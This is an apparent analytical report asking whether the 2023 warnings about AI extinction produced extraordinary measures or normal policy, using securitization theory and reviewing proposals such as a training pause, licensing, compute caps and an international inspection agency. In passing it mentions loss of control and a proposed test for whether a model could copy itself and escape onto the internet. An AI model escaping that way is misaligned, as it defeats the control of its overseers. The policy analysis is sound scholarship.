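# Did the 2023 Warnings about AI Lead to Extraordinary Measures or Normal Policy?

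## The 2023 warnings and the idea of securitization

In 2023 many of the people who build and study artificial intelligence warned publicly that it might one day wipe out humanity, and several political leaders repeated the warning. Governments and companies then adopted a range of measures on AI, from voluntary commitments to statutes. Securitization theory, a body of work in international relations, holds that a leader who successfully presents something as a threat to survival can act in ways that ordinary politics would not allow. Governments that treated terrorism as such a threat after September 2001 suspended civil rights and built large surveillance programmes. Whether the AI warnings opened the way to anything comparable depends mostly on the measures adopted, but also on who made the claim and what they asked for.

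### The letter, the statement and the echoes

The most influential warnings of 2023 were two short texts. The first was *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies. The letter is dated 22 March, but *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (Mila, 2023) dates the signing to 29 March. Bengio, a Turing Award winner, founded Mila, a research institute in Quebec. Other early signatories included Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook; the businessman Elon Musk; the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak; and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. The letter had 27,565 signatures by 5 May 2023, according to the institute, and 31,810 by August 2026.

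The signatories are best known for demanding a pause of at least six months in the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. They also wanted regulators dedicated to AI, tracking of large pools of computing power, outside audits, liability for harm and public money for safety research. In a single paragraph they warned of propaganda, lost jobs and "loss of control of our civilization", but they never used the word "extinction". They also complained that "unelected tech leaders" were making decisions that belonged to society at large. Apart from the pause, most of what they asked for was ordinary policy.

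On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published the second text, the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. Its signatories held that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reported more than 350 signatures at release. This time the heads of the leading companies signed: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing Award winner, also signed, as did professors at Chinese universities and a researcher from the Russian Association of Artificial Intelligence. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that no leader from Meta had signed.

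This report calls the claim in that sentence, that advanced AI threatens the survival of humanity as a whole, the 2023 framing. The organisers deliberately kept the text short because people found the most severe risks hard to raise, and a single sentence might make that easier. As a result, the May statement names a specific threat but asks only that it be treated as a priority. In the press release, the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, called for guardrails, new institutions and an effort equal to the one against nuclear war, but the signatories did not sign up to any of that. The March letter did make specific demands, though it described the threat rather vaguely.

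António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, took up the claim within two weeks. On 12 June, in *Secretary-General's opening remarks at press briefing on Policy Brief on Information Integrity*, Guterres (2023) said that scientists and experts had declared AI an existential threat on a par with nuclear war, and added, "We must take those warnings seriously." He soon turned to the subject of the briefing, hate and lies on digital platforms, which he called a "clear and present global threat". He returned to AI on 18 July, at the UN Security Council's first debate on the subject. In *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*, Guterres (2023) said that the creators of generative AI had themselves warned of "potentially catastrophic and existential risks". He welcomed calls for a new UN body, perhaps modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency or the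 Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, and announced an advisory board as a first step.

Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, read the May sentence in full to the European Parliament on 13 September. The proposals she drew from it in *2023 State of the Union Address* (von der Leyen, 2023) were fairly modest. She urged quick adoption of the AI Act, a bill already before the Parliament that she called "pro-innovation". She also proposed an expert panel on AI, modelled on the one for climate, and offered AI start-ups time on European supercomputers.

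The fullest treatment by a head of government was a speech that Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, gave on 26 October, a week before he hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) also quoted the May statement, and said himself that in the most unlikely but extreme cases humanity could lose control of AI completely. His government published its analysis of the risks the same day, including an assessment by the intelligence services, a step he called highly unusual. Yet he told listeners not to lose sleep over extinction and said he had no wish to be alarmist. He said leaders had a responsibility to act, but the British answer was "not to rush to regulate". Instead, he announced a government institute to test new models.

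### Securitization theory

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). Buzan and Wæver were the leading figures of the Copenhagen School, a group of scholars at the Copenhagen Peace Research Institute. Security had traditionally meant a state's ability to defend itself by force, but in the 1990s a new generation of researchers wanted to extend the term to poverty, human rights and the environment. According to Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), the Copenhagen scholars worried that this would bring the state's emergency practices into all those fields. They therefore kept survival as the core meaning of security and asked how an issue comes to be treated as a matter of survival.

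They answer that an issue becomes a security issue when somebody declares it one. They drew on the philosopher J. L. Austin, who pointed out that some utterances are acts. A person who says "I do" at a wedding is getting married, not describing a marriage. In the same way, a minister who declares the nation in mortal danger is trying to change what the government is allowed to do next.

The theory has five parts. The securitizing actor is whoever makes the declaration, usually someone with power or authority. The referent object is what the actor presents as being in danger and having a legitimate claim to survive. This is often the state, but it can be an industry, a religious community or the planetary climate. The existential threat is a danger to the referent object's survival, so an ordinary harm, even a large one, does not qualify. The audience is the people the actor has to convince,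 who may include the public or other members of the elite. The extraordinary measure is an action that breaks or suspends rules that would otherwise bind the actor. In the words of the 1998 book, a state that invokes security is "claiming a right to use whatever means are necessary". Scholars dispute how much rule-breaking this takes.

Securitization theory places issues on a scale. Some issues are not the government's concern. Others are political, and officials handle them through normal politics, meaning ordinary law and procedure with room for bargaining and trade-offs. An issue becomes securitized when an audience accepts that it is too urgent and grave for normal politics. Issues can also move back down the scale, which the Copenhagen scholars generally preferred. But some writers on climate change argue that the danger is so dire that governments should securitize it, and someone who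 takes the 2023 framing at face value might well say the same of AI.

Whether an issue has been securitized does not show whether the danger is real. Critical Legal Thinking points to road accidents, which kill far more people each year than terrorists do. Governments treat road accidents as a fact of life but have fought wars over terrorism. A government could adopt extraordinary measures against an imaginary danger, or respond to a real one with ordinary policy such as a consultation paper. Asking whether AI became securitized therefore leaves open whether the 2023 signatories were right about extinction.

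### When humanity is the thing in danger

Most securitizations concern a state or something inside it, but the referent object of the 2023 framing is the whole human species. In 2009, Buzan and Wæver named this larger kind macrosecuritization. Its referent object is bigger than any single state, such as the West, socialism, Islam or, at the upper limit, humanity. A prime minister has an army and a treasury to protect a country, but nobody holds a comparable office on behalf of humanity. A macrosecuritization therefore has to work through states, above all the most powerful ones.

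Nathan Sears, a political scientist, argued in 2023 that the great powers usually fail at macrosecuritization, which means treating a danger as a threat to all humanity. He examined ten attempts at it, on dangers that included atomic energy, biological weapons, the ozone hole, climate change and AI. In his account, leaders who frame a danger as a threat to humanity lean toward cooperation, mutual restraint and some limit on sovereignty, while those who frame it as a matter of national security turn to military strength and deterrence, and come to see rivals as more dangerous than the technology. Sears found that the national security framing tends to prevail and that the common danger then goes unmet or gets worse. That link is partly a matter of definition, because he counts failure to combat the threat as part of failed macrosecuritization. Still, both framings appear in the speeches of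 2023. Before von der Leyen raised the risk of extinction, she told the same audience that keeping a European edge in critical technologies was a "national security imperative" and asked for money to invest in AI. Sunak used the humanity framing when he defended his invitation to China by saying that a serious strategy had to engage all the leading AI powers, but he also said that only nation states have the power and legitimacy to keep their people safe.

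### Moves and requests

In the 1998 theory, a securitizing move is the declaration itself, even before anyone has accepted it. This definition leaves it unclear whether a group of professors can make one. Rita Floyd, a security scholar at the University of Birmingham, thinks they cannot. In *Extraordinary or Ordinary Emergency Measures* (2016), she reserves the term for speakers who can act on the threat themselves or order others to act, as a government can order its police and a militia leader his men. Anyone else who describes an issue as a matter of survival, typically to move it up the agenda, is making a securitizing request.

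Floyd's reason is that the terms would otherwise shift in meaning from case to case. If a pressure group counts as the securitizing actor, then the government it lobbies becomes the audience, even though the government is the one that will act. In her example, a government declares a political group a threat to national security, and an independent militia, without instructions, sets out to kill the group's members. On her account, the killings are simply a crime and do not make this a case of securitization by the government. The militia could securitize the issue on its own behalf, but that would be a separate case.

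She also describes a move as a warning to an aggressor, a promise to protect the referent object, or both. When people cause a danger unintentionally, as with climate change, there is no aggressor to warn, so the move is only a promise. Loss of control over AI seems to fit this case too, unless a future AI system counts as the aggressor, and no speaker in 2023 was addressing one.

By this standard the two open letters were requests. The March signatories asked laboratories to stop and governments to step in if they would not. The May signatories asked the world in general to make the risk from AI a priority. A few officeholders signed in May, including Ted Lieu, a member of the US House of Representatives, and Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, but neither could commit a government by signing. The company heads are harder to classify. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei could not direct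 a state, but they could direct their own firms, and Floyd expressly allows actors other than states to securitize. Their signatures could therefore be read as moves confined to their own companies, which is a reason to examine the companies' later conduct. They seem better read as requests, though, since the May letter contains no promise about what any signatory would do.

The politicians had different powers to act on their warnings. Guterres could convene a board but could not order any member state to act, so his speeches were closer to requests. Von der Leyen's Commission proposes European laws, which the Parliament and the member states' governments then have to pass. Sunak had a government to direct, and "we will keep you safe" is a promise of protection in Floyd's sense. If any of these speeches was a securitizing move, it was Sunak's, though it was a hesitant one. He made the promise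 to the British public, not to humanity, and it covered terrorism, fraud and cyber-attacks as well as loss of control.

The letters were only appeals, so the test is what governments said and did afterwards, and what companies did where they could act on their own. Some of the strongest proposals, including the pause, never became policy. Other measures did take effect. The US government imposed reporting duties on AI developers under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct, fund and question private industry for national defense. Several governments set up AI safety institutes, companies made voluntary commitments, and states signed pledges at a series of international summits. Legislators passed the EU's AI Act and several US state laws. Most recently, in 2026, the United States turned to compulsion and pre-release review.

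## How to tell an extraordinary measure from normal policy

Scholars who define securitization the same way still disagree about how far a government must go to meet the definition. Some look for broken rules, and others for new powers or unusual haste. Rita Floyd asks only that the government change its behaviour and cite the threat as the reason. The same reporting duty for AI companies could pass one test and fail another, so the choice of test can determine the answer.

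### Two pages of the 1998 book

The disagreement starts in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. On page 26, Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde list the components of a successful securitization as "existential threats, emergency action, and effects on interunit relations by breaking free of rules". ("Interunit relations" are the dealings that states and other actors have with one another.) If all of these are necessary, a warning that leads only to ordinary legislation is not a successful securitization. But on page 25 they "do not push the demand so high" as to require that anyone adopt an emergency measure. Someone only has to argue that a threat is existential, and the argument has to resonate widely enough that emergency measures would be legitimate.

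Floyd thinks the passages can be reconciled if the theory has stages. On her reading, an audience's acceptance is enough to securitize an issue, but the securitization succeeds only when extraordinary measures follow. This reading seems fair, and it oddly implies that if the relevant audience in 2023 accepted that AI threatens human survival, AI was already securitized, even if every later measure was routine.

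It is hard to know whether that happened. Mark Salter, in a chapter of *Securitization Theory* (Balzacq, 2011), objects that resonance is too unstable to measure, and that scholars who rely on it end up discussing what a government might have done but did not. *'Securitization' revisited* (Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka, 2015) also calls the 1998 criteria vague, and adds that there are often several audiences with different expectations. A law or an executive order can at least be read, which is a good reason to start with the measures.

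### Floyd's legal definition of the exception

The demanding test on page 26 owes much to Carl Schmitt, the German jurist who held that the sovereign is whoever decides on the exception. In his picture the executive alone declares the emergency and chooses the response, and the law does not restrain it. Floyd argues that few securitizations in today's liberal democracies look like this. Governments tend to go to the legislature and ask for new laws that spell out what they may do, so the rule of law survives in form at least. Drawing on legal scholars who wrote about the war on terror, she counts a liberal democracy's response as exceptional in any of these situations:

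1. The legislature passes new laws to govern the crisis, and those laws are permissible only because of the threat.
2. The government receives new emergency powers, which are likewise permissible only because of the threat.
3. The state turns its existing emergency law or its security agencies on an issue that is new or that they have not handled before.

Whatever a government can do under existing non-emergency law is non-exceptional.

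The condition "only because of the threat" excludes most new laws, since they would be just as lawful if nobody had mentioned a danger. A duty to label a product, for example, does not become exceptional because its sponsors spoke of catastrophe. In some countries a court will decide whether the threat was needed to make the law permissible. Elsewhere the analyst has to judge whether the same law would have been acceptable without the threat, which brings back some of the guesswork that Salter wanted to avoid.

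The provision on existing emergency law and security agencies is looser, because a measure can qualify without anyone losing a right or a legislature voting. The US government's use of the Defense Production Act to question AI developers might qualify, for example. Read literally, the provision would even cover an intelligence agency's first report on a new technology. A measure that is exceptional on this ground alone is therefore rather weak evidence that a government went beyond normal politics.

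Floyd later tightened the definition. Her 2019 book *The Morality of Security* refers to "emergency laws" where she had earlier written "new laws". In her *Symposium introduction* to a published debate about the book, she explains that she is mainly concerned with measures most reasonable people would ordinarily find unacceptable, largely because of the harm or violence they risk. She had suggested a similar test in 2016 for autocracies and non-state actors. The test is vague, but AI companies have no emergency statutes to invoke, so judging their measures requires something like it.

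Fiona de Londras, a legal scholar who took part in the debate, doubts that "emergency" is the right word. She cites Resolution 1373, which the UN Security Council adopted unanimously 17 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. It required every member state to change its criminal law to suppress the financing of terrorism. Later resolutions added other duties, such as collecting airline passenger data. Almost all of this was lasting, since states changed their laws permanently and the UN built permanent offices to supervise them. If an exception has to be a passing emergency, de Londras argues, then either the largest security project of the past generation was not securitization or the theory does not cover it. Floyd conceded the point. So a permanent law is not automatically normal policy, though one might still expect a government that claims an emergency to say when it will end.

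### Securitized without being extraordinary

In the same 2016 article, Floyd makes a separate and more radical argument, which is that a securitization can succeed without any extraordinary measure. She sets three conditions. An actor identifies a threat that justifies a response. Then that actor, or someone under its instructions, changes its behaviour. Finally, the actor justifies the change by pointing back to the threat. (The 2023 letters, as requests, do not meet the first condition.)

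Floyd's reason is that the Copenhagen School is inconsistent, a criticism she takes from the scholar Felix Ciută. The School holds that security is whatever political actors make of it, yet its members decide from outside whether an actor's response counts as security. Floyd would leave that to the people who make the policy. If they regard what they are doing as a security response to the threat they named, it is one. The change can be small, such as a new task for an existing agency. The threat does not have to be existential, and the actor does not even have to be sincere. The researcher needs to find a justification of the form "in a case like this, we do Y to deal with Z".

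On this view, whether a measure was extraordinary and whether AI was securitized are different questions. If a minister warns that AI could end humanity and cites that warning to open a small research office on an ordinary budget, the minister has securitized AI under Floyd's revised theory, but nothing exceptional has happened under Floyd's legal definition. If a government applies an emergency statute to AI chips and talks only about jobs and exports, the measure may well be exceptional, but it has no connection with the 2023 framing. If the government talks instead about a rival's army, it may have securitized AI as a danger to the nation, not to the species.

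One concern is that far too much will now count. Floyd answers that this is a problem only for scholars who think they understand securitization better than its practitioners do. Her answer is not entirely convincing, because a term that covers both a prison camp and a research office does little to show how far a government went. Floyd seems to have recognized this herself. Her 2019 book deals only with exceptional measures, and she warns there that without the exception it is unclear what separates securitization from ordinary political attention. In her reply to critics, she explains that the more harmful measures raise the moral question most sharply, and admits that her position across different writings is "somewhat disorderly".

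*Evidence of securitization in the economic sector of security in Europe?* (Floyd, 2019) shows how much the answer depends on which test is used. It applies three tests, from strict to lenient, to two episodes from 2013: Russia's use of economic pressure to stop Ukraine's president from signing an agreement with the European Union, and the EU and International Monetary Fund bailout of Cyprus, whose conditions led Cyprus to impose severe controls on the movement of money. Salter's test, which looks for new executive powers, proved too demanding for these cases. Sarah Léonard's, which looks for policies that are out of the ordinary for that issue in that setting, found securitization in Cyprus but not in the Russian case. Only Floyd's own test clearly found it in both. She concludes that economic securitization exists and deserves study. A sceptic could instead conclude that a test lenient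 enough to find securitization in both cases might find it nearly anywhere.

### New powers and fast laws

Salter's test comes closest to the ordinary meaning of "extraordinary". He holds that the actor that raised the alarm has to gain new or emergency powers, and that continuing existing policies under a more alarming name is not enough. His main example is the US detention camp at Guantanamo Bay. The United States had faced violent groups before, including the Weathermen, a militant organisation of the 1970s, without claiming a right to waterboard their members. After 2001 it said that a new threat required new powers of interrogation. Government lawyers argued that existing law already allowed the methods, but Salter replies that their opinions were themselves new. A government can therefore take an extraordinary measure while insisting that its existing powers already covered it.

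Salter is less strict elsewhere in the same passage, where he accepts a public change in policy, budget or even discourse. That standard is much easier to meet, and most governments would have met it on AI by the end of 2023.

He also separates accepting that a threat is real from accepting the remedy. After September 2001 the American public largely agreed that al-Qaeda was an existential threat, and the government created a new agency to tighten airport security, but passengers, airlines, privacy experts and some officials still fought over the screening itself. Officials and technologists in the defence establishment supported a plan to search public and private records for signs of terrorism, but it failed when the wider public heard of it. Similarly, a politician who convinces people that AI is dangerous may still fail to win their support for a particular law.

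In the closing chapter of Balzacq's collection, Michael Williams asks Salter how many rules a government has to break and how important those rules have to be. He also asks whether a series of minor regulatory changes would count if officials described each of them as a matter of security, or whether only a spectacular decision at the top would. Floyd thinks the objection fails because Salter requires that the policy be new and that the power go to the actor who made the move. But these requirements specify who must gain power, not how much, and even a change as small as an extra line on a reporting form is new.

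Floyd's own criticisms of Salter seem stronger. His test does not show whether a government adopted a policy because of the threat or was planning it anyway. He also hoped to make room for less dramatic measures, but he is still looking for exceptional ones, because new executive powers are already exceptional by Floyd's legal definition.

Williams suggests treating the difference as one of degree. He draws on Hans Morgenthau, a founder of the realist school of international relations, who thought that any issue could become political in Schmitt's sense if people felt strongly enough about it, with deadly violence at the extreme. Issues could also cool again. A government's response to AI could then be more or less intense, with the open breaking of fundamental rules at the end of the scale. This approach is a reason to avoid a simple yes or no about a measure that is unusual in one respect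 and routine in the rest, though it provides no cutoff between the extraordinary and the normal.

In Paul Roe's account of how governments make policy, normal politics involves debate and deliberation, and the legislature takes time to scrutinise what the executive wants. Securitization brings "silence and speed". A government can fast-track a bill through parliament so that members have little chance to study or amend it, and the resulting law is properly enacted but has had little scrutiny. Floyd accepted in 2016 that this happens, but thought it left the original theory untouched, because Roe was still looking for something extraordinary and had merely found it in a new place.

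In the symposium on Floyd's book, Roe argued that the process, not the outcome, makes a measure exceptional, since a legislature can deliberate at length and still authorise terrible things. Floyd replied that the two are hard to separate, because the concentration of power in a small elite is itself an outcome. She added that a harmful policy made in the normal way differs from securitization because it involves no claim of threat. That last claim is doubtful, since legislators can debate a threat slowly. Roe seems right that a slow process can produce severe measures, so it makes sense to record speed and severity separately. Speed is ambiguous evidence, however, because legislatures also rush budgets and bills that nobody wants to discuss. A fast vote matters more if the government gave the threat as the reason for the hurry.

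### Routine security and risk management

All the tests so far assume an identifiable act to examine. Jef Huysmans questions this in *What's in an act?* (2011). He argues that grand declarations of danger have become less important than banal practices and devices that he calls "little security nothings". None of them would seem extraordinary on its own, so a researcher who waits for a dramatic decision will miss the change.

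Wæver responded by asking how Huysmans could recognise these things as security if nobody had presented them that way. Floyd tries to take a middle position. She still requires a decisive moment, when an actor changes its behaviour after naming a threat, but the change can be unremarkable. The dispute is part of a wider division between "philosophical" and "sociological" readings of the theory, which Vuori (2025), in *Securitization as a context-changing speech act*, still treats as central after 35 years of debate. Philosophical readers concentrate on what the declaration itself does, and sociological readers on context, power and everyday practice.

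Huysmans's argument implies that AI measures should be examined together as well as one at a time. A register of large models, a reporting form and an agreement to share test results might amount to more in combination than each does alone. Anyone who argues this has to show that the measures did combine and that officials or companies gained new powers. Otherwise, any gradual growth in paperwork could be mistaken for an extraordinary measure.

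Olaf Corry would call much of this "riskification" rather than securitization. In *Securitisation and 'riskification'* (Corry, 2012), he describes securitization as involving an existential threat and exceptional measures against a dangerous outsider. Riskification deals with the conditions that make harm possible, and it leads to permanent programmes that reduce a society's vulnerability and improve its capacity to govern. Requirements to test AI models and report on them would fit this description quite well.

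Climate policy is a precedent that favours Corry's view, or at least a close parallel to AI. According to *Politics for the day after tomorrow* (2012), climate politics is full of the language of crisis and apocalypse but has mostly produced piecemeal, technical solutions typical of risk management, and rarely exceptional measures. The article attributes this to the way apocalyptic politics combines the logics of security and risk. If so, modest regulation after frightening rhetoric is a recognisable pattern and doesn't imply that the speakers of 2023 were insincere.

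Floyd rejects Corry's distinction for the same reason she rejects the Copenhagen School's test. The scholar again decides whether officials are doing "security" or "risk" without asking how the officials themselves see it. Her objection is strong when a scholar uses the label to say what officials really believed, but much weaker when the label only describes the measure, because a testing programme can be permanent whatever its director calls it.

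### The four questions

These arguments suggest four questions to ask of every AI measure.

1. **What legal power did the actor use?** This comes from Floyd's legal definition and from Salter. The answer may be an ordinary statute, a new power, or an emergency law or security agency applied to a new subject. A company may have used no legal power beyond its freedom to run its own business.
2. **What procedure did the actor follow?** This is Roe's question. It covers the time allowed for debate, the chance to amend or comment, and any step that the actor skipped.
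3. **Which rule or right did the measure override?** This comes from page 26 of the 1998 book. A new burden is not enough, because all regulation burdens somebody. The measure has to set aside a protection or limit that would otherwise have held. Floyd's later emphasis on harm helps to judge how serious that was.
4. **Which threat did the actor cite as justification?** This comes from Floyd's revised theory. The answer should name the danger and whom it endangers, so that a measure taken to save humanity is not confused with one taken to beat a rival.

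The questions about power, procedure and rights help show whether a measure was extraordinary, while the question about the threat helps show whether it was part of a securitization and, if so, what was being securitized. The answers can be matters of degree, an approach taken from Williams.

These questions do not cover whether the public agreed, although the 1998 authors say that the audience decides, because Floyd shows that acceptance and action have no fixed relationship. A government can convince people of a danger and then do nothing, or fail to convince them and act anyway. Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka cite Roe's work on the Iraq war, in which Tony Blair, then the British prime minister, lacked public support in 2003 but won the vote he needed in Parliament. The question about procedure already covers votes of that kind.

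### Detention without trial and safety reporting

A set of questions like this is useful only if it gives the expected answers in easy cases. Detention without trial after September 2001 is probably one of the clearest examples of an extraordinary measure in a democracy, and the British case is a convenient test because the government had to state its legal grounds. The Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001 allowed the home secretary to detain foreign nationals indefinitely, without charge, if he suspected them of international terrorism and could not deport them.

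The detention power was new, and Britain could take it only by suspending part of its obligations on the right to liberty under the European Convention on Human Rights. The convention permits this in war or another public emergency "threatening the life of the nation", which is nearly a definition of an existential threat. Britain cited the threat of terrorism of the kind seen on 11 September. Parliament passed the long act containing the power in about a month. In 2004 Britain's highest court accepted that there was an emergency but ruled that the detentions were disproportionate and discriminated against foreigners. Parliament replaced the power the following year.

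This measure counts as extraordinary by the criteria on page 26, in Salter and in Roe, and by both Floyd's legal definition and her revised theory. Only the strictest reading of Schmitt would exclude it, because ministers asked Parliament first and judges reviewed the result afterwards. By that standard, hardly any measure in a functioning democracy could qualify, so finding that AI policy had not would be uninformative.

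Safety reporting is an example of normal policy. In the United States, an aircraft operator has to notify the National Transportation Safety Board immediately after an accident. A drug manufacturer has to tell the Food and Drug Administration about serious and unexpected side effects within 15 days of learning of them. The agencies act under ordinary statutes and normally publish such rules in draft for comment. Companies have to hand over information they might prefer to keep, but the rules don't override any protected right. They are meant to prevent deaths among passengers and patients, not to save a nation or a species. Corry could use either scheme as a model of risk management.

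However, the case exposes a weakness in Floyd's revised theory. Officials identified a danger, changed what they did, and cited the danger to justify the change. Since she does not require an existential threat, drug safety would count as a securitization if the people in charge of it thought of it as security rather than health policy. It may be right that it doesn't count, but that result depends entirely on how they describe their work.

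The answers can also conflict. If a legislature copied the drug-reporting rule for AI developers after the usual hearings and gave human extinction as its reason, the power, the procedure and the effect on rights would be ordinary, and only the threat would be different. By the standard on page 26 of the 1998 book, this would be a failed securitization. Corry would call it risk management, and Floyd would call it a successful securitization by ordinary means, provided the legislators saw it as security policy.

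## Measures proposed in 2023 and not adopted

Four prominent proposals in 2023 were a pause in training the most powerful models, licences for the companies that build them, a legal cap on computing power, and an international agency with inspectors. Governments adopted none of them. The licences and the agency would have been less extraordinary than they sound, because states have long regulated drugs and nuclear power in much the same way.

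### The six-month pause

The March letter called for a public pause that outsiders could verify. If the laboratories did not agree quickly, governments were to "step in and institute a moratorium". During the pause, companies and independent experts would write shared protocols to make systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". The Future of Life Institute said that other AI research could continue, so the pause would have applied only to the few companies able to train a model larger than GPT-4.

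The signatories named no law under which a government could impose the moratorium. A legislature could have passed one, though probably too slowly to be useful, or a government could have used emergency powers. Either way, companies would have temporarily lost the freedom to do lawful research on their own computers. The signatories listed as precedents human cloning, changes to the human germline, eugenics, and gain-of-function research, which can make pathogens more dangerous in order to study them. The restrictions on these were less dramatic than they may seem. Many countries ban human cloning by ordinary statute, and the US government paused some gain-of-function research in 2014 by withholding federal grants. Withholding grants would not have stopped AI companies, which are mostly privately funded. Ordering a private company to stop immediately would have been a much stronger step,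 and probably an extraordinary one.

The British government published a policy paper on AI on 29 March, just as the letter was making news. Ministers promised to "avoid heavy-handed legislation which could stifle innovation", according to GBH's *Tech leaders urge a pause in the out-of-control artificial intelligence race* (2023). Officials had presumably written the paper before they saw the letter, so it is evidence of the government's existing position rather than a reply.

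American senators discussed the pause at a Judiciary subcommittee hearing on 16 May. In the rush transcript, *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023), Josh Hawley, a Republican, asks the witnesses whether to stop for six months. None of them gave him a plain yes. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had signed the letter, said he had meant it in spirit, not literally. He preferred to delay the release of systems to 100 million people until outsiders had reviewed them. Altman said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to do so in the next six months. He thought audits and safety standards mattered more than a "calendar clock pause". Christina Montgomery of IBM doubted that a pause was practical.

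The senators who gave their own view of a pause were blunter. Richard Blumenthal, the Democrat in the chair, said that "the world won't wait" and pointed out that America's adversaries were moving ahead. Cory Booker, another Democrat, said that "there will be no pause", because nobody could enforce one and the companies were in a race.

These remarks came from two senators and were not a decision by Congress. Booker treated the lack of an enforcer as decisive, although a successful securitization would let a leader claim the missing powers. Blumenthal gave concern about rivals more weight than the case for common restraint, as one would expect from Sears's work.

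### Licences for frontier models

Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, told Altman and the other witnesses to assume that a "berserk wing" of the AI community could use the technology "to kill all of us", and to name the rules they would make. Altman proposed a new agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke licences. Under his proposal, a model would have to pass specific tests before release, such as one for whether it could copy itself and escape onto the internet, and independent auditors would check the results.

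Asked where to draw the line, he said the easiest measure was the amount of computing power used in training, but he would have preferred a list of dangerous capabilities, such as helping to create new biological agents. He did not think the models of 2023 needed a licence. Licensing was for what might come later, as companies approached artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.

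Licensing would have required Congress to pass a statute, and the developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time, would have lost the freedom to build and release them without permission. That burden is serious but familiar. Lindsey Graham, a Republican, pointed out that nobody can simply decide to build a nuclear power plant, and Marcus compared the idea to the approval of new drugs. A licensing law would probably count as non-exceptional under Floyd's legal definition, because legislatures license dangerous products without claiming an emergency. Free speech is a harder problem, because American courts have sometimes treated computer code as speech protected by the First Amendment. A researcher who wanted to publish a model might therefore have called the licence a form of censorship, an argument that the owner of a reactor doesn't have.

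Licensing had far more support than the pause. The law firm Pillsbury listed Graham, Booker, Richard Durbin and Peter Welch as senators at the hearing who backed a federal AI agency. Montgomery preferred to let existing regulators police particular uses of AI. Hawley said agencies usually end up controlled by the industries they regulate, and that letting injured people sue would be better. Blumenthal warned that companies would "run circles around" a new agency that lacked money and scientists. In September 2023 he and Hawley nevertheless published an outline for a law that included a licensing body, but Congress did not enact it.

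Apart from Kennedy's question, extinction played little part in the hearing. Hendrix records Blumenthal saying that perhaps his biggest nightmare was the loss of millions of jobs. Hawley listed harms including lost jobs, invasions of privacy, manipulation and damage to elections, and asked whether he had missed anything. The hearing also took place two weeks before the May statement. The failure of licensing is therefore rather weak evidence about how Congress received the 2023 framing.

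### A cap on computing power

Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group Control AI, wanted governments to forbid the largest training runs. He wrote *Taking control* (Miotti, 2025) for the Bletchley summit of November 2023, despite its later date. He proposed a cap of 10^24 floating point operations, or a trillion trillion steps of arithmetic, which he described as around the size of ChatGPT. Outside estimates put GPT-4, which was already on sale, well above the cap, so companies could not have built another model like it. Developers working below the cap but above a lower "danger threshold" would have had to prove to a regulator that their systems were safe. Only a single international laboratory could have worked above the cap.

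Miotti also proposed that the American or British executive begin by issuing an order prohibiting training above the limit. It would then build what he called a "kill switch", consisting of a register of large projects, a small staff to watch for danger, and the means to make a company or its computing supplier halt. Officials would hold regular drills, perhaps by taking ChatGPT offline for a few minutes. Most of the major AI powers would then sign a treaty within a year of the summit. Signatories would use sanctions and export controls on advanced chips to press other states to join.

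This proposed cap is the clearest example from 2023 of a possible extraordinary measure on AI. A president or prime minister would have banned by order what had been lawful the day before, citing human extinction as the reason. Companies would have lost some control over their own property, and states that had never consented would have been pressured to obey. A cap debated and passed by a legislature would have been milder and closer to an arms control law.

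No government adopted a cap on training computation, and there is little sign that any came close. A week before the summit, Sunak said that Britain would not rush to regulate. Legislators later wrote compute thresholds into law. A developer that uses more training computation than the threshold has extra duties but may continue.

### An atomic energy agency for AI

Six days after the Senate hearing, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), by Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, made a similar proposal at the international level. It said that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than even artificial general intelligence, would probably require "something like an IAEA", the agency that inspects nuclear facilities. The new agency could inspect systems, demand audits and restrict how widely a company deployed a model. It would deal with existential risk and leave other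 questions, such as what an AI may say, to individual countries. The proposal also suggested that the leading developers might agree to limit how fast capabilities grew each year.

Such an agency would have bound developers, and it would also have required governments to admit foreign inspectors to data centres that hold commercial and perhaps military secrets. The International Atomic Energy Agency, however, relies on states signing agreements to let its inspectors in. It can report a breach to the UN Security Council but cannot force entry. Accepting inspectors by treaty is ordinary diplomacy, even if the subject is human survival. The arrangement would become extraordinary only if some states imposed it on others.

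There is good evidence that officials considered and declined the idea of an agency with powers of monitoring, verification and enforcement. *Governing AI for Humanity* (United Nations, 2024), the final report of the advisory board that Guterres had announced, was published in September 2024 and said the case for such an agency "has not been made thus far". It added that member states had little interest in an expensive new organisation. It recommended a small office within the UN Secretariat instead, partly because the board wanted something achievable within a year. The board was only advisory, but its members had consulted governments at length.

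### Who would act for humanity?

Some scholars had reason to welcome this caution. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, respond to an article in which Sears proposed basing security policy on the survival of humanity. They fear that whoever claims to protect humanity also gets to decide what humanity needs. That role would probably fall to states that are already powerful, and the result might serve "a hegemonic set of interests posing as humanity".

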